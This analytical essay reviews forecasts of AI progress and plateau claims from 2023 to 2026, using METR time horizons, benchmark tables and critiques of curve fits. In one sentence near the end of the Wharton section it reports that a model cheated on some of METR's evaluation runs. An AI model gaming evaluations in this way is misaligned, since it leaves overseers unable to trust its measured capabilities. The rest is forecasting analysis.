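Bill Gates told the German newspaper Handelsblatt in October 2023 that there were many reasons to believe GPT technology had reached a plateau. The Decoder's *Bill Gates does not expect GPT-5 to be much better than GPT-4* reports that he acknowledged many good people at OpenAI disagreed and he could be wrong. His standard for a big improvement was the leap from GPT-2 to GPT-4, which he called incredible.

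Some of the coverage went further than Gates did. Das (2023) ran under the headline *ChatGPT, Generative AI have peaked, OpenAI’s GPT-5 won’t be much better*, which extended the claim to the whole field. In the same interview, according to the translation in BizPac Review (2023), Gates expected AI software to become more accurate and much cheaper within two to five years, making reliable new applications possible. Two weeks later, Fortune (2023) reported his prediction that everyone would have an AI assistant within five years. Gates was claiming that the underlying models were near a ceiling but that the products would keep getting better. The reports mention no measurements that support this.

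METR's time horizons allow a comparison between GPT-5 and the leap Gates admired, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* gives GPT-2 a horizon of about two seconds and GPT-4 one of about five minutes. That is a little over seven doublings in four years, or one about every seven months. METR's first estimate for GPT-5 was 2 hours 17 minutes, nearly five more doublings in 29 months, or one about every six months. The GPT-2 figure is crude, since it depends on tasks that take people a few seconds. Still, the gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was smaller mainly because it came over a shorter period.

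Progress in the 12 months after the interview also contradicted him. By October 2024, a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the longest time horizon on METR's measure, at about 28 minutes, more than five times GPT-4's.

But someone who had followed only OpenAI's main line of models could have believed him for quite a while. GPT-4o, released 14 months after GPT-4, had a horizon of about nine minutes, which was less than double GPT-4's, even though horizons usually doubled about every seven months. Epoch's index also rose slowly in that period. Calling this a plateau exaggerated a real slowdown, and it was a mistake to infer from the slowdown that the next generation of models would be much the same.

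### The reports of November 2024

In November 2024, doubts came from inside the companies. The Information reported on 9 November that OpenAI's next large model, Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Some employees thought it was no better than its predecessor at certain tasks, such as coding. Bloomberg then reported similar disappointments at Google and Anthropic.

Reuters then published *OpenAI and others seek new path to smarter AI as current methods hit limitations* (2024), in which Ilya Sutskever said that results from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. His view carried weight because he had co-founded OpenAI and was one of the earliest and most influential believers in scale. He also said that "scaling the right thing matters more now than ever," and did not claim that AI had stopped improving. Much of the article described what the right thing might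 be, in particular OpenAI's o1 and the technique of letting a model work longer on its answer.

This was a claim about one method. The evidence came mostly from unnamed sources, and outsiders had no measurements to check it against. The people who spoke openly had a stake in the question. Sutskever had recently started Safe Superintelligence, where he planned to do something different from larger rivals, and Sam Altman, who posted that there was no wall, was selling the models in question.

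The claim about pretraining held up fairly well over the following year, as GPT-4.5 would soon illustrate, but the wider reading, that the best systems would stall, proved wrong. In November 2025 METR estimated the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 2 hours 42 minutes, nearly six times the 28 minutes of the leading model a year before, and much of the gain came from training models to reason. Even the pretraining plateau may have been only a pause. When Google released Gemini 3 that month, Oriol Vinyals credited better pretraining for much of the improvement and wrote that he saw no walls ahead, though he was one of the project's leaders and so was also speaking about his own product.

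In *Is AI progress slowing down?* (December 2024), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, with Benedikt Ströbl, set out the doubts about scaling carefully and thought it premature to declare its end. They noted how quickly the industry had shifted from believing bigger models would be enough to putting its confidence in reasoning, and concluded that its leaders were not much better at forecasting than informed outsiders.

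They themselves forecast that reasoning, or inference scaling, which means using more computing power while a model answers, would bring rapid but unpredictable and uneven gains in the short term. They expected it to help most where an answer is clearly right or wrong, as in mathematics and coding, and less in work such as writing. They also argued that capability gains are only weakly connected to economic effects, which depend on how fast companies build products and people adopt them.

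The prediction of "unpredictable and uneven" progress has held up better than any of the plateau claims. Models improved rapidly in mathematics and coding, while METR found in November 2026 that they lag on tasks that call for judgment, which is the kind of unevenness predicted. The prediction held up partly because it was compatible with a wide range of outcomes and included no test score that would have shown it to be wrong.

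### GPT-4.5, February 2025

On 27 February 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.5, which reporters had known as Orion. It was the company's largest model at the time and cost $75 per million input tokens (words or parts of words), 30 times the price of GPT-4o. Marcus called it a nothing burger, and an expert consulted by Ars Technica called it a lemon. OpenAI had stated in the first version of the model's safety document that GPT-4.5 was not a frontier model, but later removed that sentence.

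Unusually, the evidence was public. OpenAI published scores for GPT-4.5 next to those of GPT-4o, its older general model, and o3-mini, a small reasoning model.

| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini (high effort) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 53.6% | 71.4% | 79.7% |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 30.7% | 38.0% | 61.0% |
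| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 38.2% | 62.5% | 15.0% |

The first two columns show no sign of a plateau. The larger model scored higher on all four tests, and much higher on SimpleQA, which depends most on knowledge. The case for diminishing returns comes from the third column, where a model that cost about $1 per million input tokens beat the most expensive one on three of the four tests, by 50 points in mathematics. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 from its API that July.

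GPT-4.5 is good evidence that pretraining alone had become an inefficient way to improve mathematical and programming ability, but it was poor evidence about the best systems at those tasks, which in February 2025 were reasoning models, unlike GPT-4.5. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released three days before GPT-4.5, had a time horizon of about an hour. Less than 12 months later, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, and even the lower end of its very wide confidence interval was 5 hours.

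### GPT-5, August 2025

GPT-5 followed on 7 August 2025. Altman had spent months raising expectations, and the reaction was harsher. Within a week, The New Yorker had published Cal Newport's *What if A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?* (2025). Marcus called the model overdue, overhyped and underwhelming. Some critics claimed that progress had stalled for now, others claimed that large language models would never lead to human-level intelligence, and many switched between the two claims.

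Their evidence was mainly that GPT-5 fell short of what people had expected from its name. In *GPT-5*, Wildeford recalls that GPT-3 could follow instructions to some extent where GPT-2 was hardly useful, that GPT-4 could ace a bar exam, and that o1 and o3 introduced reasoning. He considered the other releases smaller updates and placed GPT-5 among them.

That impression is accurate, and an unbroken exponential would also produce it. OpenAI had released o3 in April 2025, less than four months before GPT-5. If the time horizon doubles every seven months, it should grow by a factor of 2^(3.7/7), or about 1.4, in that time. METR estimated horizons of 1 hour 32 minutes for o3 and 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5, a factor of 1.5. GPT-4 had come 33 months after GPT-3, so a user who expected a jump of the same size from GPT-5 expected nearly three years of progress in four months. When companies release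 models more often, each new one is a smaller step, and progress can feel slow even while it speeds up.

Evidence from the next 12 months clearly pointed against a stall. METR added longer tasks to its suite and raised its estimate for GPT-5 to 3 hours 34 minutes. In the spring of 2026, it put Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, at least four times as long. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, found that scores in language, reasoning, coding and mathematics had all risen in 2025, but warned that the benchmarks were becoming less reliable.

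At least one sceptic has conceded that he seemed to have been wrong. *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane* had objected that people with very short timelines were drawing straight lines on graphs because they had little else to support their forecasts. He added the concession in a note at the top in 2026.

### Stanford's AI100 report, November 2026

The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, or AI100, asks a panel of experts every five years to assess the field. Its third report appeared on 10 November 2026. As Constantin (2026) summarises it in *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road*, scaling powered the main advances of the past five years but is now running short of new, high-quality data, and computing power for the largest models costs too much. The panel expects the next phase to depend on smarter algorithms, smaller models and more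 time to reason.

The report seems more optimistic than that headline, which could easily be read as another announcement that AI has peaked. *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream* (Smith, 2026) lists as one takeaway that constraints on data and computing power are shifting the frontier towards reasoning. Like Sutskever's claim two years earlier, this claim is about one method, and it was no longer new by November 2026, since the shift to reasoning models had begun in September 2024. The last takeaway describes the pace of the past five years as unprecedented and adds that, if it is sustained, the next five should surprise us just as much.

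The AI100 takeaway also doesn't conflict with the AI Index, which the same Stanford institute publishes and which Mint's *The AI World Order, and India's place in it* summarized as "AI isn’t plateauing. Instead, it’s accelerating." The takeaway is about one of the ways developers achieve results, rather than the results themselves, which the AI Index passage covers.

The 12-month window for scoring the AI100 report ends in November 2027. The part about cost is the easiest to check, since developers will either keep training much larger models or stop. The panel has reason to be modest about the rest. Stanford HAI's talk *AI100* (2026) was to end with a review of the 2021 panel's predictions and a discussion of why insiders in the field had underestimated how far scaling would go.

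### Schrittwieser's reply

The best-known response to the plateau claims is Julian Schrittwieser's *Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again* (September 2025), which he published on his own site seven weeks after GPT-5's release. Schrittwieser worked on the game-playing programs AlphaZero and MuZero at DeepMind before moving to Anthropic. He compared the talk of a plateau to the first weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic, when politicians and commentators treated a global outbreak as a remote possibility even though it was already obvious from the case numbers. He wrote that people notice AI still makes mistakes in programming and conclude that it will never work at a human level, although it could hardly program at all a few years earlier.

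He relied first on METR's chart, in which the length of tasks that models could complete had grown exponentially at a steady rate, reaching about two hours with GPT-5 and its competitors. Because METR tests mostly software work, he added GDPval, OpenAI's collection of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, in which professionals compare a model's work with a human expert's without knowing which is which. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, was already close to the experts. He argued that both trends had been so consistent that a sudden stop would be very surprising, and he extrapolated them to make three dated predictions.

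Schrittwieser predicted that models would work autonomously for a full eight-hour day by the middle of 2026. Eight hours is 1.8 doublings from GPT-5's 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. At METR's long-run pace of seven months per doubling, models would have reached it at the end of August 2026, so his forecast assumed slightly faster growth. He was right about the 50% horizon, since Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours before the deadline. However, a model with a 50% horizon of eight hours fails about half of the tasks that long, and few employers would say that someone with that record can work alone for a day. To complete eight-hour tasks 80% of the time, a model would need a 50% horizon of 32 to 48 hours, based on the ratio of 80% to 50% horizons in METR's original paper. METR's task suite could not measure horizons that long.

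*Before the end of 2026, at least one model would match human experts across many industries.* On GDPval, this forecast came true in less than three months. OpenAI reported in December 2025 that professionals judged GPT-5.2's work to be as good as or better than the expert's in 70.9% of comparisons. The forecast may not yet be true of an expert's whole job, because GDPval tasks come with complete instructions and end with a single document or file, whereas much of an expert's job is finding out what the client needs and noticing when the instructions are wrong.

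Another forecast was that models would frequently outperform experts on many tasks by the end of 2027. That deadline hasn't passed, and the forecast will be hard to prove wrong because "frequently" and "many" are vague.

Schrittwieser therefore did well, and considerably better than those he was answering. He published dates and chose public measures that he did not control, although he worked for a company that benefits from optimism. His general argument is weaker than his forecasts. Case numbers in March 2020 were a good guide because epidemiologists knew how the virus spread and how many people were still susceptible, and they could tell from this that the growth had to end. Nobody has a comparable theory of how long the methods behind AI will keep producing gains, so forecasts have to rely on a long, steady trend instead.

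### Forecasts that ran ahead of events

Optimists have a poor forecasting record too, and Marcus opened his 2022 essay with an example. In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, told a conference that people should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would outperform them within five years. Six years later, according to Nautilus, AI had not replaced a single radiologist.

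Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the safety organisation Redwood Research, is a more instructive case because he gave numbers and later checked them. Early in 2025 he thought it plausible that developers would scale up reinforcement learning fast enough for models to reach a time horizon of eight hours by that summer. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he reported that this had not happened. The horizon was doubling about every 135 days, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 historically, but he thought the faster pace might reflect a one-off jump from o3.

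He cut his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%, and his probability for 2033 from 50% to 45%. He expected a doubling about every 170 days for the next two years. He gave only a 25% chance that models would complete month-long tasks 80% of the time by the start of 2028, because that would take a doubling every 96 days. He told a commenter at Redwood Research, who had suggested that he was reading too much into a single release, that most of the update came from the year as a whole.

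The new forecast soon looked too slow. Starting from METR's revised estimate for GPT-5, a doubling every 170 days leads to about 7.5 hours in early February 2026. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 that month was 12 hours, with a margin of error that easily includes 7.5. For the end of March the forecast gives a little over 9 hours, which doesn't fit METR's estimate of at least 16 hours for Mythos Preview. In 2026 Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* described several models in a row as better than its author had expected. It put the doubling time for 2025 at roughly three and a half months, close to the 96 days that had seemed unlikely the previous August.

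Within a year, a careful forecaster had been too optimistic and then too pessimistic about the same quantity. The eight-hour horizon he had thought possible by August 2025 arrived about six months after that date. A six-month error is small when the question is whether AI progress is about to end, but it was enough to change his estimates substantially.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the nonprofit AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is the most famous forecast of fast AI progress. In it, AI systems take over AI research during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, and Eli Lifland found that progress on the quantities they had forecast had run at about 65% of the predicted speed. For example, a model in the scenario scores 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, whereas GPT-5 scored 74.9% that August.

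If that ratio persisted, an event that the scenario places in December 2027, 32 months after publication, would come after about 49 months, in May 2029. That would still be very fast progress, and it gives little support to those who expected a plateau. Critics and defenders also disagree about what the forecast was. The scenario described what its writers considered roughly the most likely course. Several of them expected at the time that the decisive steps would probably take longer, but many readers remember only the year in the title.

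The median forecast on the forecasting site Metaculus has also moved later. One of the site's questions asks when the first general AI system will arrive, defined by a set of demanding tests that include a long conversation with human judges and the assembly of a model car. The median was 2031 in December 2024, according to Benjamin Todd's *Shrinking AGI timelines* (2025), and October 2032 in July 2026, even though AI systems improved a great deal in those 19 months. The forecast is still much earlier than it was in 2020, when the median was about 50 years away. Whether arrival seems to be getting closer or further away therefore depends on the starting date chosen.

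Anthropic made the boldest forecast that is still open when it told the US government in 2025 that it expected systems with the intellectual abilities of a Nobel laureate in most fields by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* proposes counting the forecast as failed if, by the start of July 2027, AI obviously cannot automate AI research or the other kinds of work that such systems should manage. The post predicts that the forecast will fail.

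### Experts who expected too little

On benchmarks, however, the Forecasting Research Institute has found that forecasters as a group underestimated AI progress. In a 2022 tournament, it asked AI specialists and superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting contests, how likely an AI system was to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. The specialists gave an average probability of 8.6% and the superforecasters 2.3%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025.

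In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026), the institute similarly reports that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert on a newer panel is substantially underestimating progress.

These findings are compatible with the optimists' misses because the two groups forecast different things. The institute's experts underestimated test scores. Hinton and Anthropic predicted that AI would do whole jobs, and the Metaculus question requires one system that passes several different kinds of test. Scores have tended to rise sooner than forecast, while their expected consequences have come later, which is roughly what Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. But AI 2027 also predicted faster gains in scores than occurred, so the difference in what was forecast explains only some of the errors.

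### Why the record is weak evidence

Four commonly cited plateau announcements between 2023 and 2025 were old enough to check on METR's chart, and each time the leading time horizon grew at least fourfold within a year. Marcus's claim about diminishing returns is a fifth failure. If s of n past claims were correct, the chance that the next one is correct is (s + 1)/(n + 2) under Laplace's rule of succession. With none correct out of five, this rough estimate is one in seven.

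The formula assumes independent trials, but the five plateau claims were closer to repeated observations of a single trend. They all failed because that trend continued, and while it continued, any claim that it had ended was bound to be wrong. Whether AI progress stalls in 2028 or in 2060, the record up to 2026 would look the same, with a string of false alarms and no correct claim. Every S-curve has such a period before it bends.

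The record does tell us how much attention to pay to the alarm itself. Imagine that in any given year there is a 10% chance of a real stall, that commentators announce a plateau in 90% of the years with a stall, and that they also announce one in 60% of the years without. Once they have made the announcement, the probability of a stall is

0.1 × 0.9 / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.6) ≈ 14%

The announcement has raised the probability of a plateau only slightly, from 10% to 14%. If commentators announced a plateau every year whether or not one was coming, the probability would stay at 10%. Frequent false alarms make the next alarm less informative, but they don't bring the risk below 10%. It is also a mistake to treat each failed prediction as further proof that growth will continue. The 10% estimate has to be based on other evidence, such as the supply of chips and data or the pace of new ideas.

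Selective memory also distorts the count. People still quote the plateau claims that aged badly, because those are the funniest. The 2024 reports of a plateau in pretraining were largely correct, but almost nobody cites them as a successful prediction. Memory of optimistic forecasts is selective too. Sceptics remember Hinton's failed forecast about radiologists, but people now take for granted the mathematics medals that experts thought AI was unlikely to win.

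Vague wording makes both plateau claims and optimistic forecasts hard to refute. "Diminishing returns", "not much better" and "match human experts" have no agreed threshold, so anyone who scores them has to choose one, and a different choice can reverse the verdict. METR's time horizons are a convenient measure because they go back to 2019, but they favour the optimists, since developers have learned to train models on the kind of checkable task that METR uses. No one tracked good judgment or original writing over the same years, and such a measure might have made the sceptics look much better.

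## What curve fitting can and cannot show

Past claims of a plateau are a poor guide to the next one, so many people fit a curve to the measurements and look for a bend. But an S-curve hardly bends until it is near its ceiling, and AI measurements are few and noisy. METR's figures allow a rough estimate of how close a ceiling could be without anyone noticing.

### A ceiling that would not show yet

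The percentage growth rate of a logistic curve is r·(1 − y/K), where r is the initial growth rate, y is the current level and K is the ceiling. At a tenth of the ceiling, growth has slowed by only 10% from its initial rate, and at a fifth, by 20%. The larger the slowdown that could go undetected in the data, the closer the ceiling could be.

When METR (2026) enlarged its task suite in January, it estimated that time horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023, with a confidence interval from 107 to 161 days. Growth with a doubling time of 161 days is about a fifth slower than growth with 131. A logistic curve's growth rate has fallen by a fifth (1 − y/K = 0.8) when the curve reaches a fifth of its ceiling. METR's estimate therefore could not rule out a ceiling only five times the present level, which is about 2.3 doublings away, or ten months of progress at the old pace. Metavert's *METR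 Benchmarking* gives slightly different figures from METR's data file as of October 2026, 129 days with an interval from 104 to 158, but they lead to almost the same answer.

This calculation overstates what the data can show, because METR's interval is for the average slope since 2023, and a logistic curve slows down most at the end. The current slope could be much lower than the average.

A property of the logistic curve gives a rough idea of how much lower. If the curve starts far below its ceiling, its value as a fraction of the original exponential's and its growth rate as a fraction of the original rate are both about 1 − y/K, where y is its current value and K is the ceiling. At a fifth of the ceiling, it has reached 80% of the exponential's value and is growing at 80% of the original rate. Between the releases of GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, there was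 time for about 7.5 doublings of 131 days. If the average slope was a fifth lower, there were only six. The curve would then be 1.5 doublings behind the exponential, or at 0.35 times its value. That would put it at 65% of its ceiling, growing at about a third of its original pace, with less than one doubling left.

That is a worst case, since it uses only the average slope and ignores the shape. Someone who looked at the individual points might notice the latest ones falling below the trend. In METR's data they rose above it, and the doubling time since 2024 was 89 days. But the individual points are uncertain too. A week before the new estimates, METR (2026) warned that the error bars on a single horizon have usually been a factor of about two in each direction, and that it was unclear whether the true figure for Claude Opus 4.5 was 3.5 hours or 6.5.

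Waiting for more data does more to distinguish exponential growth from a plateau than improving the fit would. The next table compares the future growth of a system at a fifth of its ceiling with growth that continues at the original rate.

| Time from now | No ceiling | Ceiling at five times the present level |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2.6 times the present level | 2.0 times |
| 1 year | 6.9 times | 3.2 times |
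| 2 years | 48 times | 4.6 times |

After six months the gap is still smaller than the usual error on one measurement. After a year it is about as large as that error, and after two years it is tenfold, which is clear without statistics.

The choice of tasks can also create the appearance of a slowdown this large or hide a real one. METR's older suite gave a doubling time of 165 days since 2023, so changing the suite made growth look about a quarter faster, even though the two sets of models mostly overlapped. Under the new suite, METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. It considers them an improvement but had no rigid rule for selecting them.

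### The Wharton fit

Ge and colleagues, two of whom work at the Wharton School, nevertheless put a date on the bend. Their simplest curve is

h = γ·σ(δ₁·d + δ₂)

where h is a model's time horizon, d its release date, σ the logistic function and γ the ceiling. This is the curve with its inflection point on 6 June 2025. Their second curve multiplies a base model's ability by a boost from reasoning:

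h = γ₁·b(d)·(1 + γ₂·r(d))

Here b is the S-curve with its inflection point in November 2024, and r is the one with its inflection point in June 2026, which counts only for reasoning models. They also tried replacing the S-curves in the product with exponentials and with splines, which are flexible curves made of joined polynomials. To compare the fits, they calculated the mean squared difference between each curve and METR's horizons. The square root of that number is a typical error, which must be in minutes because in hours it would exceed every horizon in the data.

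| Curve | What the curve was fitted to | Mean squared error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single S-curve | Horizons | 27.37 | 5 minutes |
| Product of S-curves | Success or failure on tasks | 203.69 | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential | Logarithms of the horizons | 339.93 | 18 minutes |
| Product of splines | Success or failure on tasks | 511.80 | 23 minutes |
| Product of exponentials | Success or failure on tasks | 2,874.67 | 54 minutes |

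The single S-curve has by far the lowest error in the table, but it is also the only curve that Ge and colleagues fitted by minimising that error. The product of exponentials, in the last row, becomes an ordinary exponential when γ₂ is close to zero, so it could have reproduced METR's curve almost exactly. Its error is more than eight times that of METR's curve because Ge and colleagues fitted it by minimising a different quantity. The ranking therefore doesn't show which shape is right. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the comparison unfair, that they tested every curve on the same models they had fitted it to, and that their curves have more adjustable numbers than METR's.

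Measuring the error in minutes also gives nearly all the weight to the newest models. On METR's older suite, GPT-4 had a horizon of 5.4 minutes and GPT-5 had one of 138. A 20% error is about one minute for GPT-4 and 28 minutes for GPT-5, so after squaring, the GPT-5 error counts roughly 650 times as much. An S-curve that fits the 2025 models well and reaches half its ceiling in June 2025 doubles about every 80 days before it bends. Extended back ten doublings to March 2023, it gives GPT-4 a horizon of about 12 seconds. This is too low by a factor of more than 20, but it adds no more to the total squared error than a five-minute error on GPT-5 would.

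Fitting a curve to the logarithms of METR's time horizons suits the data much better than fitting it to the horizons in minutes, because METR's measurement errors are proportional to the horizon and a logarithmic fit treats a factor of two as the same error everywhere. METR's interval for GPT-5 ran from 68 to 281 minutes, so a curve that passes within five minutes of the estimates is fitting noise. There is still a case for using minutes if the aim is to predict how many hours of work AI can take over, since a miss on a model with a two-hour horizon then matters more than a miss on one with a five-minute horizon.

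METR also tried an S-curve in its original paper and, as Ge and colleagues report, found an inflection point far in the future. The other team fitted the same kind of curve to much the same measurements and put the inflection point eight months in the past. Counting errors differently can apparently move the ceiling as much as the small differences in the data that METR had warned about.

### The ceiling it implied

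Ge and colleagues do not state their ceiling in the text, but it follows from the inflection point, where a logistic curve is at half its ceiling. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had a horizon of 94 minutes, and xAI's Grok 4, released in July, had one of 109. The curve must have been at about 100 minutes at the inflection point on 6 June, which puts the ceiling at about 200 minutes.

METR had already published a higher figure on 19 December 2025, seven weeks before the date on the preprint, when it added Claude Opus 4.5 to its chart with a horizon of 289 minutes. The interval, from 110 to 1,268 minutes, was too wide for this alone to refute the ceiling. The list of 15 models ends a month before that addition, with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. On 20 February 2026, METR added Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon, after a correction in March, is 11 hours 59 minutes, or 3.6 times the implied ceiling.

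The new task suite accounts for some of the difference, since it raised the estimates of most recent models. The largest increase among them was 55%, for GPT-5. Raising the ceiling by the same percentage gives 310 minutes, but the estimate for Opus 4.6 is still more than twice that. Only the bottom of its confidence interval, at about five hours, is close to the raised ceiling.

The product of S-curves is harder to dismiss because its reasoning component was forecast to pass its inflection point only in June 2026. Until early July, its forecast was close to METR's exponential with a seven-month doubling time, which reaches about seven hours by July if it starts from GPT-5's original horizon. Measured horizons were well above that by the spring, so both forecasts were probably too low. The plateau that distinguishes the S-curve forecast after July is hard to check against METR's chart. According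 to Metavert, METR's June results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR counted the runs in which the model cheated, and METR considered none of these results robust.

The version of the paper for ICML 2026, one of the main machine-learning conferences, has a firmer title, *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, without the earlier question mark or the phrase "a competing hypothesis". Its abstract still puts the inflection point in the past and adds a call for better ways to evaluate AI forecasts, but it doesn't mention the implied ceiling or Opus 4.6. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* uses the fit as its leading example of an S-curve drawn too early.

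Still, the preprint's stated aim was to show how fragile forecasts of exponential growth are, and it calls a plateau plausible rather than established. The fit mostly shows that its own forecast is fragile. The claim that has failed is the specific one that the curve bent in June 2025 on the way to a ceiling of a few hours.

### The theorem

Ge and colleagues also prove a theorem about products of S-curves, which doesn't depend on METR's data. Suppose that capability is the product of k components, each an S-curve between 0 and 1, with inflection points at evenly spaced times α, 2α and so on up to kα, where α is at least 2. Before time 0 the product grows roughly like e^(kx), with x for time. Between the first inflection point and the last, it is approximately

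f(x) ≈ exp(−(α/2)·(k − x/α)²)

After the last one it is nearly flat, and always between a quarter and 1.

The growth rate of a single component is 1 − σ, which is close to 1 well before its inflection point and close to 0 well after. When quantities multiply, their growth rates add, so the growth rate of the product is roughly the number of components that have not yet matured. If the product of three components doubles every four months at first, the doubling time rises to six months once one component matures and to twelve months once two have. Growth stops when all three have matured.

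The eventual plateau is unsurprising, because a product of finitely many numbers that never exceed 1 can't exceed 1 either. The theorem is useful because it shows how the plateau arrives, in steps and with plenty of apparent growth until late. It doesn't specify how many components there will be. If researchers add a new component each time an old one matures, the growth rate stays constant for as long as they continue.

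The theorem also doesn't fit the history very well. It assumes that all the components are growing from the start, so the percentage growth rate can only fall, but METR's trend became steeper after 2024. The curve that Ge and colleagues fitted can become steeper, because its reasoning factor, 1 + γ₂·r(d), barely changes while r is small and then adds to the growth. This is more realistic, but the formula differs from the one in the proof. Ge and colleagues say that validating the assumption that components multiply still needs substantial work, and that only knowledge of the field can settle whether another breakthrough as large as reasoning is coming.

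### How firm is the figure of twelve hours?

The case against the 200-minute ceiling depends heavily on one measurement, Opus 4.6 at twelve hours, which METR also obtained by fitting a curve. In March, METR (2026) examined how much that estimate depends on the choices made in the fit.

When METR changed all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to successes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record had improved. Under METR's formula, a strong model should almost always succeed on very short tasks, so a few careless failures there make the whole fitted curve slope more gently, which lengthens the 50% horizon. Without those failures, the curve is steeper and the 80% horizon nearly doubles to over two hours.

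METR then tried eleven other ways to estimate a horizon from success rates, some with a different formula and some with none. Between reasonable methods, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 and its 80% horizon by a factor of two. METR also found that a logistic curve with the same steepness for every AI model best predicted results on groups of tasks left out of the fit, so estimating a separate steepness for each model, as METR does, seems to add more noise than information.

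A handful of tasks affected Opus 4.6's horizon even more. Without the tasks that METR has made public, its horizon falls by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes, while most models' horizons change by only 5 to 10%. Almost all of the drop comes from the five machine-learning research problems in METR's suite that were taken from the RE-Bench benchmark. Opus 4.6 succeeded on every attempt at one of these problems, which Opus 4.5 had always failed. METR considers the scores legitimate because Anthropic told it that it had not trained on the public tasks, and because Opus 4.6 does well on optimisation problems generally.

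The human task times are also uncertain. METR only had estimates of how long some tasks take people, and about 80% of those estimates were within a factor of four of the true value. The longest listed times are more likely than others to be overestimates, which inflates the horizons of the models that can do those tasks. Correcting for this might lower the leading horizons by about 30%, but METR couldn't rule out anything from no change to a 60% reduction.

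Most of these corrections lower the newest models' 50% horizons and affect older ones less. Errors that grow with capability can hide a slowdown or make growth look faster than it was. The mistake METR fixed in March, for example, had raised the horizons of strong models and lowered those of weak ones. The corrections are modest relative to the whole trend, though. A 30% reduction is half a doubling, or about two months of progress. Even a 60% reduction would leave Opus 4.6 at 4.8 hours, above the original ceiling of 200 minutes but slightly below the ceiling adjusted for the new suite.

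### Four shapes for the same history

METR fits one curve per model and then draws a line through the results. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, instead estimates everything together. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that accounts for some questions being harder than others. The formula has the same form as the one behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, but it compares a model's ability with the difficulty of a single task rather than a whole benchmark. A task's difficulty is the sum of a part that rises with the logarithm of the time humans take and a random part specific to that task. The random part was large enough that a task one standard deviation harder than average for its length was as hard as a typical task almost five times as long.

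The reanalysis then compares four shapes for the growth of ability over time: a straight line, a quadratic curve, a power law, and an S-curve with a ceiling. Ability is on a logarithmic scale, so a straight line means exponential growth of the horizon, and a quadratic curve means superexponential growth. A power law can bend either way. All four predicted task results about equally well, and they agree about the past. The dates below are the average forecasts for two very long 50% horizons, with 95% intervals.

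| Shape | Horizon of one month | Horizon of 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 – May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 – October 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 – October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 – March 2032) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 – January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 – January 2033) |
| S-curve | Almost never | Almost never |

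Some forecasters use a horizon of 125 years as the level at which AI could fully automate programming. The three curves without a ceiling give dates that differ by ten months for the first milestone and by two and a half years for the second. A curve with a ceiling fits the data no worse, but it almost never reaches these milestones.

I would not take "almost never" at face value, however.

The Bayesian method starts from prior assumptions and updates them on the data, so if the data hardly constrain the ceiling, its estimated height must come largely from those assumptions. The post reports no check of how the forecasts change with different priors. It also fits a fifth curve, in which ability becomes infinite at a specific date, and the estimated date barely moved from the prior.

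The scoring method also limits what the comparison could show. It leaves out one observation at a time and predicts it from the rest, which usually include results from later models. A curve that fills gaps in a series well can still be bad at extending it. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) instead compares candidate curves on later data not used to fit them.

### METR's replies

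Thomas Kwa, first author of METR's original paper, replied under the post that the reanalysis had left out models from before 2023. He guessed that the best fits for the whole period since 2019 would be a straight line and a power law that bends slightly upward. A second version of the reanalysis included the older models. The four shapes still fitted about equally well, but the data now had a visible kink that was hard to fit with a single smooth curve.

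Korenblit, a data-science undergraduate, later fitted two straight lines with a break between them in early 2024. The line after the break was nearly eight times as steep as the line before it. But in a statistical comparison with a single straight line, the broken line received only 64% of the weight, which he called "a lean, not a clear win". If a bend that large is hard to establish after two years, a gradual slowdown of a fifth is unlikely to show up.

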